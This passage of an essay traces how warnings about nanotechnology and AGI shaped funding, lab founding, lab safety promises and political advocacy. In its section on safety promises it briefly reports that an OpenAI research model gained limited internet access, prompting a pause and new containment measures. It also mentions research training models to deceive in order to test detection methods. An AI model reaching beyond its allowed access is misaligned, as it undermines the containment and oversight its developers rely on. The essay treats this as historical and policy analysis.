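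Politicians did notice Drexler. Japan's trade ministry organised a symposium around his visit in 1990, as the Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* recounts, and pledged about $225 million for nanotechnology the next year. A Japanese university was already building a nanotechnology centre when he arrived, so his visit may not explain the funding. In June 1992 Drexler testified at a hearing on sustainable technology chaired by Senator Al Gore. The historian McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, describes Gore as very enthusiastic. Drexler presented nanotechnology to the senators as a route to cleaner manufacturing and a higher standard of living.

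### The initiative of 2000

Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, turned political interest in nanotechnology into a budget. He wanted to rid the field of its wilder claims and make it a national priority. According to Smith's *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program* (1998), the United States still had no formal nanotechnology policy in April 1998, although reports from the RAND Corporation, the Defense Department and the National Academy of Sciences had called for better coordination. Roco took a proposal for about $500 million a year to the White House in March 1999, and President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000.

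The government's definition of nanotechnology determined who would benefit. It covered work at a scale of 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) that exploited the unusual behaviour of matter at that size. This included much existing chemistry, physics and materials science, and researchers could qualify without working towards an assembler. Garfinkel (1990) had already observed that the word meant very different things to different people.

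The advocates' arguments had little to do with Drexler's warnings. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, an account by Clinton's science adviser Neal Lane and his White House colleague Thomas Kalil, lists the main ones: nanotechnology might prove as important as the transistor, it would revive the physical sciences after lean years, it would train young scientists, companies would not pay for such long-term research, and no country yet led the field. Foreign competition was a persistent theme, which fits Karnofsky's competition frame. A presidential advisory council predicted that the leading country would have a great economic and military advantage for decades.

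Federal spending rose from $270 million in 2000 to between $422 million and $465 million in 2001, depending on the account, and passed $1 billion a year by 2005. Advocates used Drexler's imagery to promote part of this spending. In 1998 Lane told Congress about manufactured objects that might repair themselves, an idea that McCray traces to Drexler's writings. Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist and the initiative's most prominent scientific supporter, told a House committee in 1999 that a golden era was about to begin. In written testimony the same year, he dismissed Drexler's version of nanotechnology as a dream that the facts of nature would always keep from coming true (Keiper 2003, *The Nanotechnology Revolution*).

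In April 2000, while Congress was considering the budget, *Wired* published an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy warned about the danger of self-copying machines and argued that scientists should give up the research. Drexler himself no longer thought an accident was likely. He had argued in 1990 that a machine built to work in a vat of special chemicals could no more survive in the wild than a car could refuel on tree sap. McCray found no direct evidence that Joy's essay affected the debate in Congress, which approved the spending increase within months.

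### How the founders lost the word

Joy's essay gave nanotechnology researchers another reason to keep their distance from Drexler. The Foresight Institute blames the essay for Smalley's hostility, saying he feared for government funding. That can't be the whole explanation, because Smalley had told Congress the year before the essay appeared that Drexler's ideas were a fantasy.

Smalley developed the criticism in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that an assembler's "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, and so would be too fat to work in such a tiny space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger holding it and not come off. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that pick up atoms one by one. He argued that molecular machines that build precise structures are clearly possible, because enzymes and ribosomes already do this inside living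 cells. The two men debated the question in *Chemical and Engineering News* in December 2003 without settling it, and Smalley ended the exchange by accusing Drexler of frightening children.

Two days later President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised $3.7 billion over four years. An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. Late in the process, Congress changed this to a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine guiding them. The New Atlantis, a journal sympathetic to Drexler, pointed out that scientists had already achieved self-assembly, so the new study could not settle anything about his proposal. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, the industry's trade group, admitted that the group had asked Senator John McCain's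 staff to have the original study removed. The group's president publicly mocked Drexler's supporters as people who lived in their mothers' basements.

Some members of Congress seem to have thought they were paying for Drexler's version. During the House debate, one of them looked forward to "an age of self-replication". *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution*, published in The New Atlantis in 2005, described a gap between what Congress expected and what federal money supported. The early products included sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers. Drexler unsuccessfully urged the president to make molecular machine systems a central priority of the initiative. Around the fiftieth anniversary of the 1959 Richard Feynman lecture that had inspired the field, Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that none of the federal research money had yet gone to the kind of nanotechnology Drexler proposed.

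Safety research, like the rest of the funding, largely bypassed molecular manufacturing. The Foresight Institute had drafted guidelines in 1999 that would forbid machines able to copy themselves in the wild, but no company had adopted them by 2003. The 2003 Act funded studies of ethical and social effects, and agencies began to test whether tiny particles were toxic. This was useful work on a real hazard, but it started small. When a centre at Rice University surveyed the literature on nanoparticles, a field with more than 12,000 citations a year, it found no documented research on their risks. Drexler said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015) that molecular manufacturing had no technical safety agenda like the one that existed for AI. By then he was calling his proposal "atomically precise manufacturing", because "nanotechnology" had come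 to refer largely to unrelated work.

### Did the ideas simply fail?

A less conspiratorial explanation is that Drexler did not persuade other scientists. Critics attacked the technical basis of his ideas in 1990 and 1991, a decade before there was a large federal programme to protect. Even Keiper acknowledged that nobody knew how to build an assembler. A funding agency that wanted results therefore had more reason to fund chemists with experiments ready to run than a vision that nobody knew how to start on.

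The physicist Richard Jones made this case in a reply to Keiper on the website of The New Atlantis. He called the story of a hijacked vision misleading at almost every point. He argued that biological machines work by principles suited to the physics of water at that scale, so they are weak evidence that the tiny gears and cogs Drexler's followers drew would work. Jones also estimated that two thirds or more of the world's nanotechnology research took place outside the United States, where the American quarrel was irrelevant. If Washington politics had been the main obstacle, molecular manufacturing should have done better in Japan, China or Korea. Yet in 2015 Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he did not expect it anywhere within ten years, though he thought a well-organised effort might achieve it.

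But scientific doubt does not explain why the study was deleted. If the claims were as weak as the industry said, a study would have been a cheap way to show it. In 2006 a National Research Council committee examined molecular manufacturing. By Drexler's summary, which Keiper considered fair, the committee found that the analysis rested on accepted science, that only experiments could show whether the idea would work, and that such research deserved support. This was far from an endorsement, but the committee did not treat the idea as a fantasy.

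Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, thinks hostility between Drexler's supporters and chemists plausibly stunted nanotechnology. He attributes the hostility partly to the supporters' habit of disparaging scientists in neighbouring fields, and partly to their courting the public before they had done much technical work. Drexler had published a technical paper in 1981, but his full technical treatment came out in 1992, six years after his popular book. Muehlhauser's investigation was quick, and he chose his cases partly because they resembled AI risk, so treating them as independent evidence about AI would be circular.

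Technical doubts are probably enough to explain why few laboratories tried to build assemblers, but fear of association probably better explains why the industry opposed even a study. The Foresight Institute concedes that the idea of grey goo did much of the damage, because scientists did not want the blame for dangers they considered impossible. A chemist who depends on public money has a motive to reassure the public, and the simplest way is to insist that the dangerous machine will never exist. Drexler's warning thus gave other scientists a reason to reject the technology he was warning about.

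It is also uncertain how much the initiative owed to Drexler. The New Atlantis claimed that nobody would have heard of nanotechnology without him. Lane credits Feynman, new microscopes that could move single atoms, and new forms of carbon, but he had reasons to leave out an embarrassing ally. McCray's account is more convincing: Drexler first brought the idea to politicians, who then funded more conventional science. Some programme would probably have existed anyway, perhaps with less money and a less appealing name, because Japan was already spending and American physicists wanted relief from flat budgets.

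### Acceleration and displacement

The physicists got the atomic bomb they had warned about sooner than they otherwise would have, and they lost control of it. Drexler's supporters were harmed in a different way. The government adopted their word "nanotechnology" and some of their promises but gave the money to other people for other purposes, which could be called displacement. People arguing about AGI outreach have concentrated on acceleration and mostly overlooked displacement.

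Credibility may explain much of the difference. By 1941 the British could show officials a calculation and a plausible route to a weapon, while Drexler could only show them designs that nobody knew how to build. Officials who believe a warning and can act on it may rush to build the technology it describes, while those who like the promise but doubt the details may fund whatever nearby research looks practical. In both cases, fear of a foreign rival did more to secure funding than fear of the technology did.

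Displacement isn't necessarily bad for safety. If molecular manufacturing is possible and dangerous, the world may have gained time when the money went to products like sunscreen instead. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* leaves open whether the delay was good or bad, since the technology could improve ordinary life but might also upset the military balance.

The bomb differs from AGI in several ways. Only a government could have paid for the Manhattan Project in the 1940s, so persuading the president mattered enormously. Companies are already building AGI with private money, so a government that joined now would be entering or redirecting an existing race. A bomb's owner also controls it, so building one first would have made sense for the United States if Germany really had been close. A misaligned AGI could harm its own builder, so racing might be a mistake even against a real rival. Belfield's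 main advice, to make sure the race is real before joining it, is therefore not enough for anyone weighing present-day calls for an AI Manhattan Project. The closest wartime equivalent to the alignment problem was the fear of igniting the atmosphere, which American physicists could dismiss with a calculation, but nobody has a comparable calculation for alignment.

Nanotechnology also differs from AGI in that nobody has built an assembler, whereas officials can use capable AI systems themselves, which makes AGI harder to dismiss as science fiction. Scientists in fields close to Drexler's mostly thought the dangers he described were imaginary, but the surveys Grace cited show that many machine-learning researchers take the dangers of their own field seriously. Governments are therefore unlikely to forget about AGI the way they forgot about assemblers.

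Alignment work is more exposed than nanotechnology was. Its vocabulary can drift in the same way, and the US government's use of "superintelligence" for AI in general suggests that the drift has begun. A ministry could set up a generous fund for "AI safety" and spend all of it on detecting fraud. In nanotechnology, the displacement of the original research at least did not speed up development of the dangerous machine, whereas companies would keep developing AGI whatever the government's safety money paid for.

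## How warnings about AGI helped to create the companies building it

People who feared AGI also helped to found or fund private companies that are developing it, including DeepMind in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. The evidence is unusually good because Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, made many of the founders' private messages public.

### DeepMind's first backers

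Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build AGI, which most investors then considered fanciful. Eliezer Yudkowsky took the goal seriously and had been warning about superintelligent AI for years. His Singularity Institute ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, with support from the technology investor Peter Thiel. Legg and Hassabis spoke at the 2010 summit, met Thiel and persuaded him to become their first major investor. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce them. Elon Musk also invested, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype who funds research on AI risk.

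Legg didn't need anyone to warn him about AI. He told an interviewer in 2011 that it was his number one risk for the century. Yudkowsky's circle helped DeepMind by giving it access to a rich man who didn't find AGI ridiculous.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $650 million. DeepMind's founders had asked for an ethics board to oversee their technology, but Google never said who sat on it. In 2021, Google ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more independence. DeepMind had about 6,000 staff in 2025 and now leads Google's AI work. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes in its parent company, so other shareholders cannot easily overrule them.

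### From a book to a rival lab

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. On 3 August, Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). *The Scouts*, a podcast episode about this period, describes a 2015 gathering that brought AI builders such as Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever together with Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Musk, because each side thought the other crazy or reckless. By the end of that year, Musk and Sutskever were founding a company together.

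Their partner Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, had published two essays in early 2015. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reproduces both. Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that Bostrom's book was the best thing he had seen on the topic. He wanted governments to watch the companies working on it, require safeguards such as computers with no network connection, and fund safety research. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and "especially" Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. He also framed AI development as a competition, hoping that regulation would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys".

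On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes this exchange and much of what followed.

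In June Altman proposed a lab of seven to ten people that would treat safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. Altman also had a letter calling for regulation, but suggested releasing it only once the lab was under way. In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*, a list of trial exhibits, includes his proposal for a safety board that would act as a "second key" for dangerous releases.

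OpenAI launched as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. Musk had insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He eventually gave about $38 million.

Musk gave a more personal explanation. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he testified in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over future digital life. Musk dated the conversation to 2015. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) begins its history of the AI race at Musk's birthday party that July, which Page attended. If Page made the remark there, it came two months after Altman had proposed the lab, so it may have strengthened Musk's resolve but did not prompt the original proposal.

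Some people who worried about AGI objected to OpenAI immediately. The founders hoped that if many people had AI of similar power, they could keep any single bad actor in check. Six days after the launch, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) argued that bad actors were the wrong thing to fear. It argued that even a villain having usable control over the first superintelligence would be cause for celebration, because nobody had a right to expect that much control. A critic sent Musk the essay in January 2016. Sutskever answered that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who was around the AI-risk scene at the time recalls that founding such a lab was a thinkable idea, though the most careful thinkers opposed it.

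### Founders who understood the danger

These emails support the conclusion of the acceleration argument but not all of its premises. Karnofsky's imagined friend joins the race because he sees that AI is powerful but not that it is dangerous. Altman and Musk saw both, and Altman had described the danger in public as plainly as any alignment researcher. They founded a lab because they thought nobody could stop AI and they did not trust Google with it. A clearer explanation of the risk would hardly have changed their minds. A credible plan for slowing everyone down might have, but nobody had one in 2015.

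Hostility also played a part, and it makes the race in the Armstrong model more dangerous. In February 2016, Musk wrote to his co-founder Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news. He thought it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, which was the same choice the American planners behind the missile gap had made.

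In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reports that he credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling a prominent critic more than seven years after OpenAI was founded, so the remark proves little by itself. The messages from 2015 are better evidence, and they confirm that fear of AGI led to OpenAI, although the writer Altman praised then was Bostrom.

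### Who ended up in charge of OpenAI

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that AGI would cost more than a non-profit could raise. Musk wanted a majority stake and the post of chief executive. According to OpenAI's own account, he registered a for-profit company that September as the proposed new structure, and left when he did not get full control. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and took investment from Microsoft.

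The non-profit's board kept the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman, but it could not enforce the decision against employees and investors who wanted him back. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyers maintained that the mission had not changed and that the non-profit's board still ran the company. By May 2026, when the case went to the jury, OpenAI was worth $852 billion. The jury took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late, as Gold and Delouya (2026) reported in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Because the case was decided on the filing deadline, it did not settle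 whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk plans to appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

### The charge that each safer lab added a competitor

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over disagreements about safety. Tallinn led the first funding round, of $124 million. Anthropic initially tried not to speed up the race. It had an early version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 but released it only in 2023, after OpenAI had released a similar chatbot, ChatGPT.

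People who distrusted the existing labs kept responding by founding new ones. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The subheading of ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023) says that the people most afraid of AI decided they should be the ones to build it. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something was going wrong, a comparison that Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* repeats.

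Gan's model suggests that the early entrants mattered more than the later ones. But it starts from a more advanced stage of AI than existed in 2021, so it can't be used to measure the harm that Anthropic's founding did that year.

OpenAI's emails show how a newcomer puts pressure on other companies. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to his staff, and asked Musk to approve raises of $100,000 to $200,000 a year each. OpenAI gave the founding team $100,000 more the next day. Two months later Brockman reported that one recruit was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook and that another had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook's research lab. Musk told him to do whatever it took. Pay at this level draws researchers into building AGI, including some who might otherwise have worked on its safety.

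OpenAI began as a newcomer, but Altman later proposed a release partly to discourage other newcomers. In 2015, the plan had been to judge a release by whether it endangered humanity. In October 2022, Altman suggested to OpenAI's board that it release a model about as capable as GPT-3, its 2020 language model, that would run on an ordinary computer. He wanted to do so before a rival did, and argued that it would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The programmer Simon Willison quotes the email, which came out in the trial.

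### The reply from inside the companies

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defends the company in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025. He is not neutral, since he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and acknowledges a large financial stake in the company.

He rejects the idea that AI companies all wish they could slow down and race only because the others do. He thinks many of them don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and that these companies would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew and would find it easier to recruit. He expects progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries left AI development. He would welcome the slower pace but thinks the loss of safety work would outweigh it.

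Karnofsky sees three ways a leading company can reduce risk. It can invent safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy, such as filters that make it harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help. It can attract staff by acting responsibly, which pushes competitors to improve. And because it has the most capable models, it can tell the world what they do. Alignment researchers, who once had little to study except arguments, can now train a model to deceive, for example, and check whether their methods detect it.

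The companies have produced results that outsiders can use. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for misaligned behaviour and published what they found. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The amount of alignment work is harder to establish because companies decide for themselves which employees count as working on safety. A team that stops a chatbot from insulting customers may be counted together with one that looks for deception.

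Some of this work has also sped up AI. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, published an alignment method that trains AI on human judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used the method to turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT, which did more than any other product to start the commercial race. An independent institute could have published the same paper, but it would not have had a product to use the method in.

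Karnofsky's argument is stronger for 2025 than for 2015. By 2025 several rich and determined companies were racing, so one company's withdrawal would have changed little. In 2015 there were far fewer, and the people who chose to compete helped to create the competition that now makes withdrawal look pointless.

### Safety promises in a race

If the reply is right, a safety-minded company should keep its promises when they become expensive. The record is mixed for all three.

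Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in 2025, too late for the report to inform the decision about whether to release it. Fortune quoted an expert in AI governance who called the report "meager". British lawmakers later accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over the delay, according to a Fortune headline that August.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work out how to control superintelligence. Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. Both resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic the same month.

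Anthropic's main promise was its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A revision in February 2026 dropped the commitment to pause alone. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it publishes safety goals and regular risk reports. It argued that if careful developers stopped and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. That may well be true, but Anthropic was founded by people who feared a race, and it gave the race as its reason for weakening a safeguard.

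Later in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down without waiting for their rivals, which complicates this picture. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These are real precautions, and a company that cared only about speed would not have given up the eleven days. But OpenAI acted after its containment had failed, and a safety policy is supposed to take effect earlier.

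On 9 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had breached its trust by breaking rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator of its models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denies that the dismissals had to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Alignment researchers are much less useful if they are afraid to report bad news.

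On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The company chose to pause alone nine months after giving up a binding promise to do so. The effect on the race is probably tiny. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down by itself gets only a fraction of the benefit of a common rule. A voluntary delay also lasts only as long as the chief executive wants it to, and nobody outside the company can enforce it.

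### Without the warnings

Large technology companies did not need to fear superintelligence to invest in AI. Google would have worked on advanced AI anyway. It had its own deep-learning team before it bought DeepMind, and in 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models. Facebook is an even better example, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, heard the warnings and rejected them. In 2016 he called Musk's fears "hysterical" and thought an AI catastrophe much less likely than disasters from disease or violence, yet his company was among the highest bidders for AI researchers.

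On AGI, large companies and the Chinese government followed demonstrations by labs that worried people had helped to start. Zuckerberg did not announce that Meta, as Facebook is now called, was aiming for general intelligence until January 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. Google had a capable chatbot by 2021 but did not offer it widely until competition from OpenAI pushed it to. Chinese companies also hurried out chatbots in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown that people wanted them, though nothing suggests that the warnings themselves influenced these companies. The Chinese government published a national AI plan in July 2017, two months after a DeepMind program beat the world's best Go player, but it may have been preparing one already.

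Without the warnings, AGI would probably still have become a commercial goal, because computers were getting cheaper and researchers published most of their methods. DeepMind might have struggled to raise its first funding. OpenAI would almost certainly not have existed in the form it took, so Anthropic's founders would not have left it to start their own company. The race might have begun a few years later, with Google well ahead. A much more exact estimate would be guesswork, since another start-up could have discovered what larger language models could do.

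Those years would have had a drawback too, because the leading developers might have been companies with few alignment researchers, no wish to hire more, and executives who found the whole subject silly. Whether starting early with worried founders was better depends on how much their alignment teams achieve before the companies build superintelligence. It may have been better if the teams' methods work on systems far more capable than people, but if the methods fail, the founders will have used up years that can't be recovered.

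## Why some alignment researchers avoided politicians, and why many stopped

The warnings that helped create OpenAI reached investors and engineers through books, blogs and private conversations. Far fewer reached politicians, partly because some people who feared AGI decided not to approach them.

### What researchers did before 2023

In December 2022 Grace wrote that there seemed to be a "quasi-taboo" on trying to slow AI down. The people around her were willing to avoid speeding AI up, but most dismissed actively slowing it. They told her that a slowdown would mainly hold back the United States, that regulators knew too little about advanced AI to control it, and that campaigning would betray friends at AI companies whose goodwill the safety field needed. She stressed that she was familiar with only part of a large field.

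Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, also had doubts. Around the end of 2020, Muehlhauser explained in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* that he didn't know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe or increase it by favouring development in states with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", and it can sharply lower the expected value of a grant. A grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units on average. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20. Open Philanthropy therefore concentrated on research, training and careers, and backed advocacy only for the few goals it had come to trust.

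In spring 2023, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled having been slightly against talking to governments, for fear that they would invest in AGI and bring it closer. In an online discussion the same year, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, an organiser of an introductory website on AI safety said that the field's thinkers had little faith in public debate and sometimes discouraged broad outreach. Another participant replied that the field had been tiny and that some of its members had gone into policy. Jason Matheny, for example, had co-chaired the task force that wrote a US strategic plan for AI in 2016. Nobody seems to have measured how common it was for researchers to avoid politicians.

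Avoiding politicians is also different from avoiding the public. Politicians could read Bostrom's bestseller like anyone else, but most voters would never have heard of the AI seminars that the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank funded by Open Philanthropy, ran for congressional staff. A person has most reason to avoid defence officials if they fear a race between states, and more reason to avoid television if they fear a garbled message.

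### Officials may hear "build it first"

In February 2023 Karnofsky wrote that he was nervous about most of the ways governments could get involved in AI, partly because he thought they were far too inclined to see AI as a competition. National-security officials are especially likely to see it that way, because their job is to ask what a rival such as China could do with a new technology. Others added that states would struggle to agree on limits, because checking what a rival does with software requires very intrusive inspections.

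The worry persisted after ChatGPT's release. One critic of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, thought such campaigning was about as likely to do more harm than good as the reverse, because most governments have more power to make things worse than to improve them. A reader replied that companies were already racing hard enough to end the world, and that governments might even slow things down by dividing the talent and computer chips. The critic answered that attention to AI could still grow. Gan's model gives the reader's argument some support, since adding a fifth lab does not increase the danger, but the model includes no lab with a state's budget or an army.

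Another essay on the same forum suggested that the danger is greatest when officials are moderately aware of AGI, because they are then most likely to race. Officials who barely think about AGI have little reason to race, and those who understand it fully may choose to slow down. If so, a briefing that leaves officials with only a partial understanding could be worse than no briefing.

The usual reply is that officials will hear from others anyway, as they did in Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI between senior European Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry (ten of them with Google), 12 with civil society and one with academics.

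The silence of safety researchers also failed to prevent talk of winning a race. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the campaign against superintelligence described below, write in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* that policymakers often assume the companies have AI under control, while people in the industry assume that regulation will fix the problem. A policy adviser told them that, as of June 2025, most of Congress did not seem to believe companies that said they were working on superintelligence. Politicians who want to win the race may therefore mean a race to build better chatbots. That makes the acceleration argument harder to apply to them, because they adopted the language of racing without grasping how powerful AGI might be.

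### Rules and agencies are hard to undo

Karnofsky's other worry was that governments are "stickier" than companies. They struggle to get rid of rules and agencies that no longer make sense. He thought people still knew too little about the key situations ahead to choose the right rules and agencies, so he wanted governments to keep their options open.

He still recommended that governments avoid increasing research that makes AI more capable, hire and educate officials who take both competition and caution seriously, and build relationships with leading AI researchers. He also wanted them to help AI companies guard against theft, and to fund alignment research through agencies such as the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. His top suggestion was to gather better intelligence on other countries' AI, which could reveal a real danger or, if there was none,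 prevent a panicked race.

These steps were cautious but still carried risk. Someone has to tell DARPA why AGI matters before it will fund alignment research, and other researchers feared that kind of conversation. Good intelligence about rivals would have helped during the missile gap, but in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues it can also make states less careful if they learn that they are nearly level.

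Later experience gives some support to the worry about stickiness. The policy writer Anton Leicht points out that a campaign to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would make little sense now. A campaign for a fixed limit on the computing power used in training would also make little sense, because the methods that make AI dangerous keep changing.

Waiting also had drawbacks. A participant in the 2023 discussion, who had joined an AI company to advise people making important decisions, had expected the field's demands to grow gradually as more people were persuaded. Instead, interest rose suddenly, and the participant wished the field had prepared some "huge asks" in advance. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind, has argued that raising awareness backfires when it comes without concrete proposals, because people put their energy into racing and founding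 new labs. On that view, Karnofsky's wish to hold off on specific rules was also risky.

*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, an essay whose author later changed their mind, proposed explaining the risk of extinction first and leaving the details of regulation open. Officials who understand the reason for a rule can update it when the technology changes. But a legislature rarely acts on a general worry, so someone eventually has to give it draft legislation.

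The risk of bad rules matters less the more likely catastrophe is. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who takes superintelligence seriously, favours light regulation because he thinks the US government is incompetent and self-serving. His opponents reply that if the chance of AI taking over is near 50%, a clumsy agency is worth accepting.

### The issue may become partisan

An issue associated with one party can stall whenever the other party holds power. American voters have not divided over AI along party lines. In a 2025 Pew poll, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted guardrails.

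Organisations have found it harder to stay neutral. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, helped create the campaign group Humans First and lent it money. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* recounts that the group launched in March 2026 with a left and a right wing, and became purely conservative in April. Its chair, Amy Kremer, had helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. She said that people in a movement need leaders they trust, and that her supporters and the left wing's disagreed about Donald Trump. Critics close to the president had also objected to the group's links with progressive donors.

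Supporters of more outreach reply that AI policy is already partisan, so silence no longer protects it. That is mostly right for Washington, but it doesn't mean that any kind of campaign would work. Transformer reported that a Humans First protest against a New Jersey data centre in July drew Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. Few of them knew much about the group beyond its name, but they could work together because they all opposed that particular data centre.

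### Expert advice or a mass movement

The sharpest dispute is about talking to the public. In September 2025, Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular campaign would damage the field's two best assets: the credibility of its experts and the public's genuine but vague support for regulation.

Leicht thinks movements need simple demands that stay the same for years, and safety policy can't supply them. Nobody can observe the probability of extinction falling either, whereas road-safety campaigners can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits. Without a clear measure of success, a movement would drift towards more popular causes, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies. Politicians could then satisfy it with AI laws that do nothing to prevent extinction.

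Leicht also expects opponents to dismiss organised protest as astroturfing, a paid campaign disguised as a spontaneous one. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. He credits the vote partly to popular opposition that nobody could plausibly blame on safety funders. He prefers narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that campaigned against AI-generated images of child abuse.

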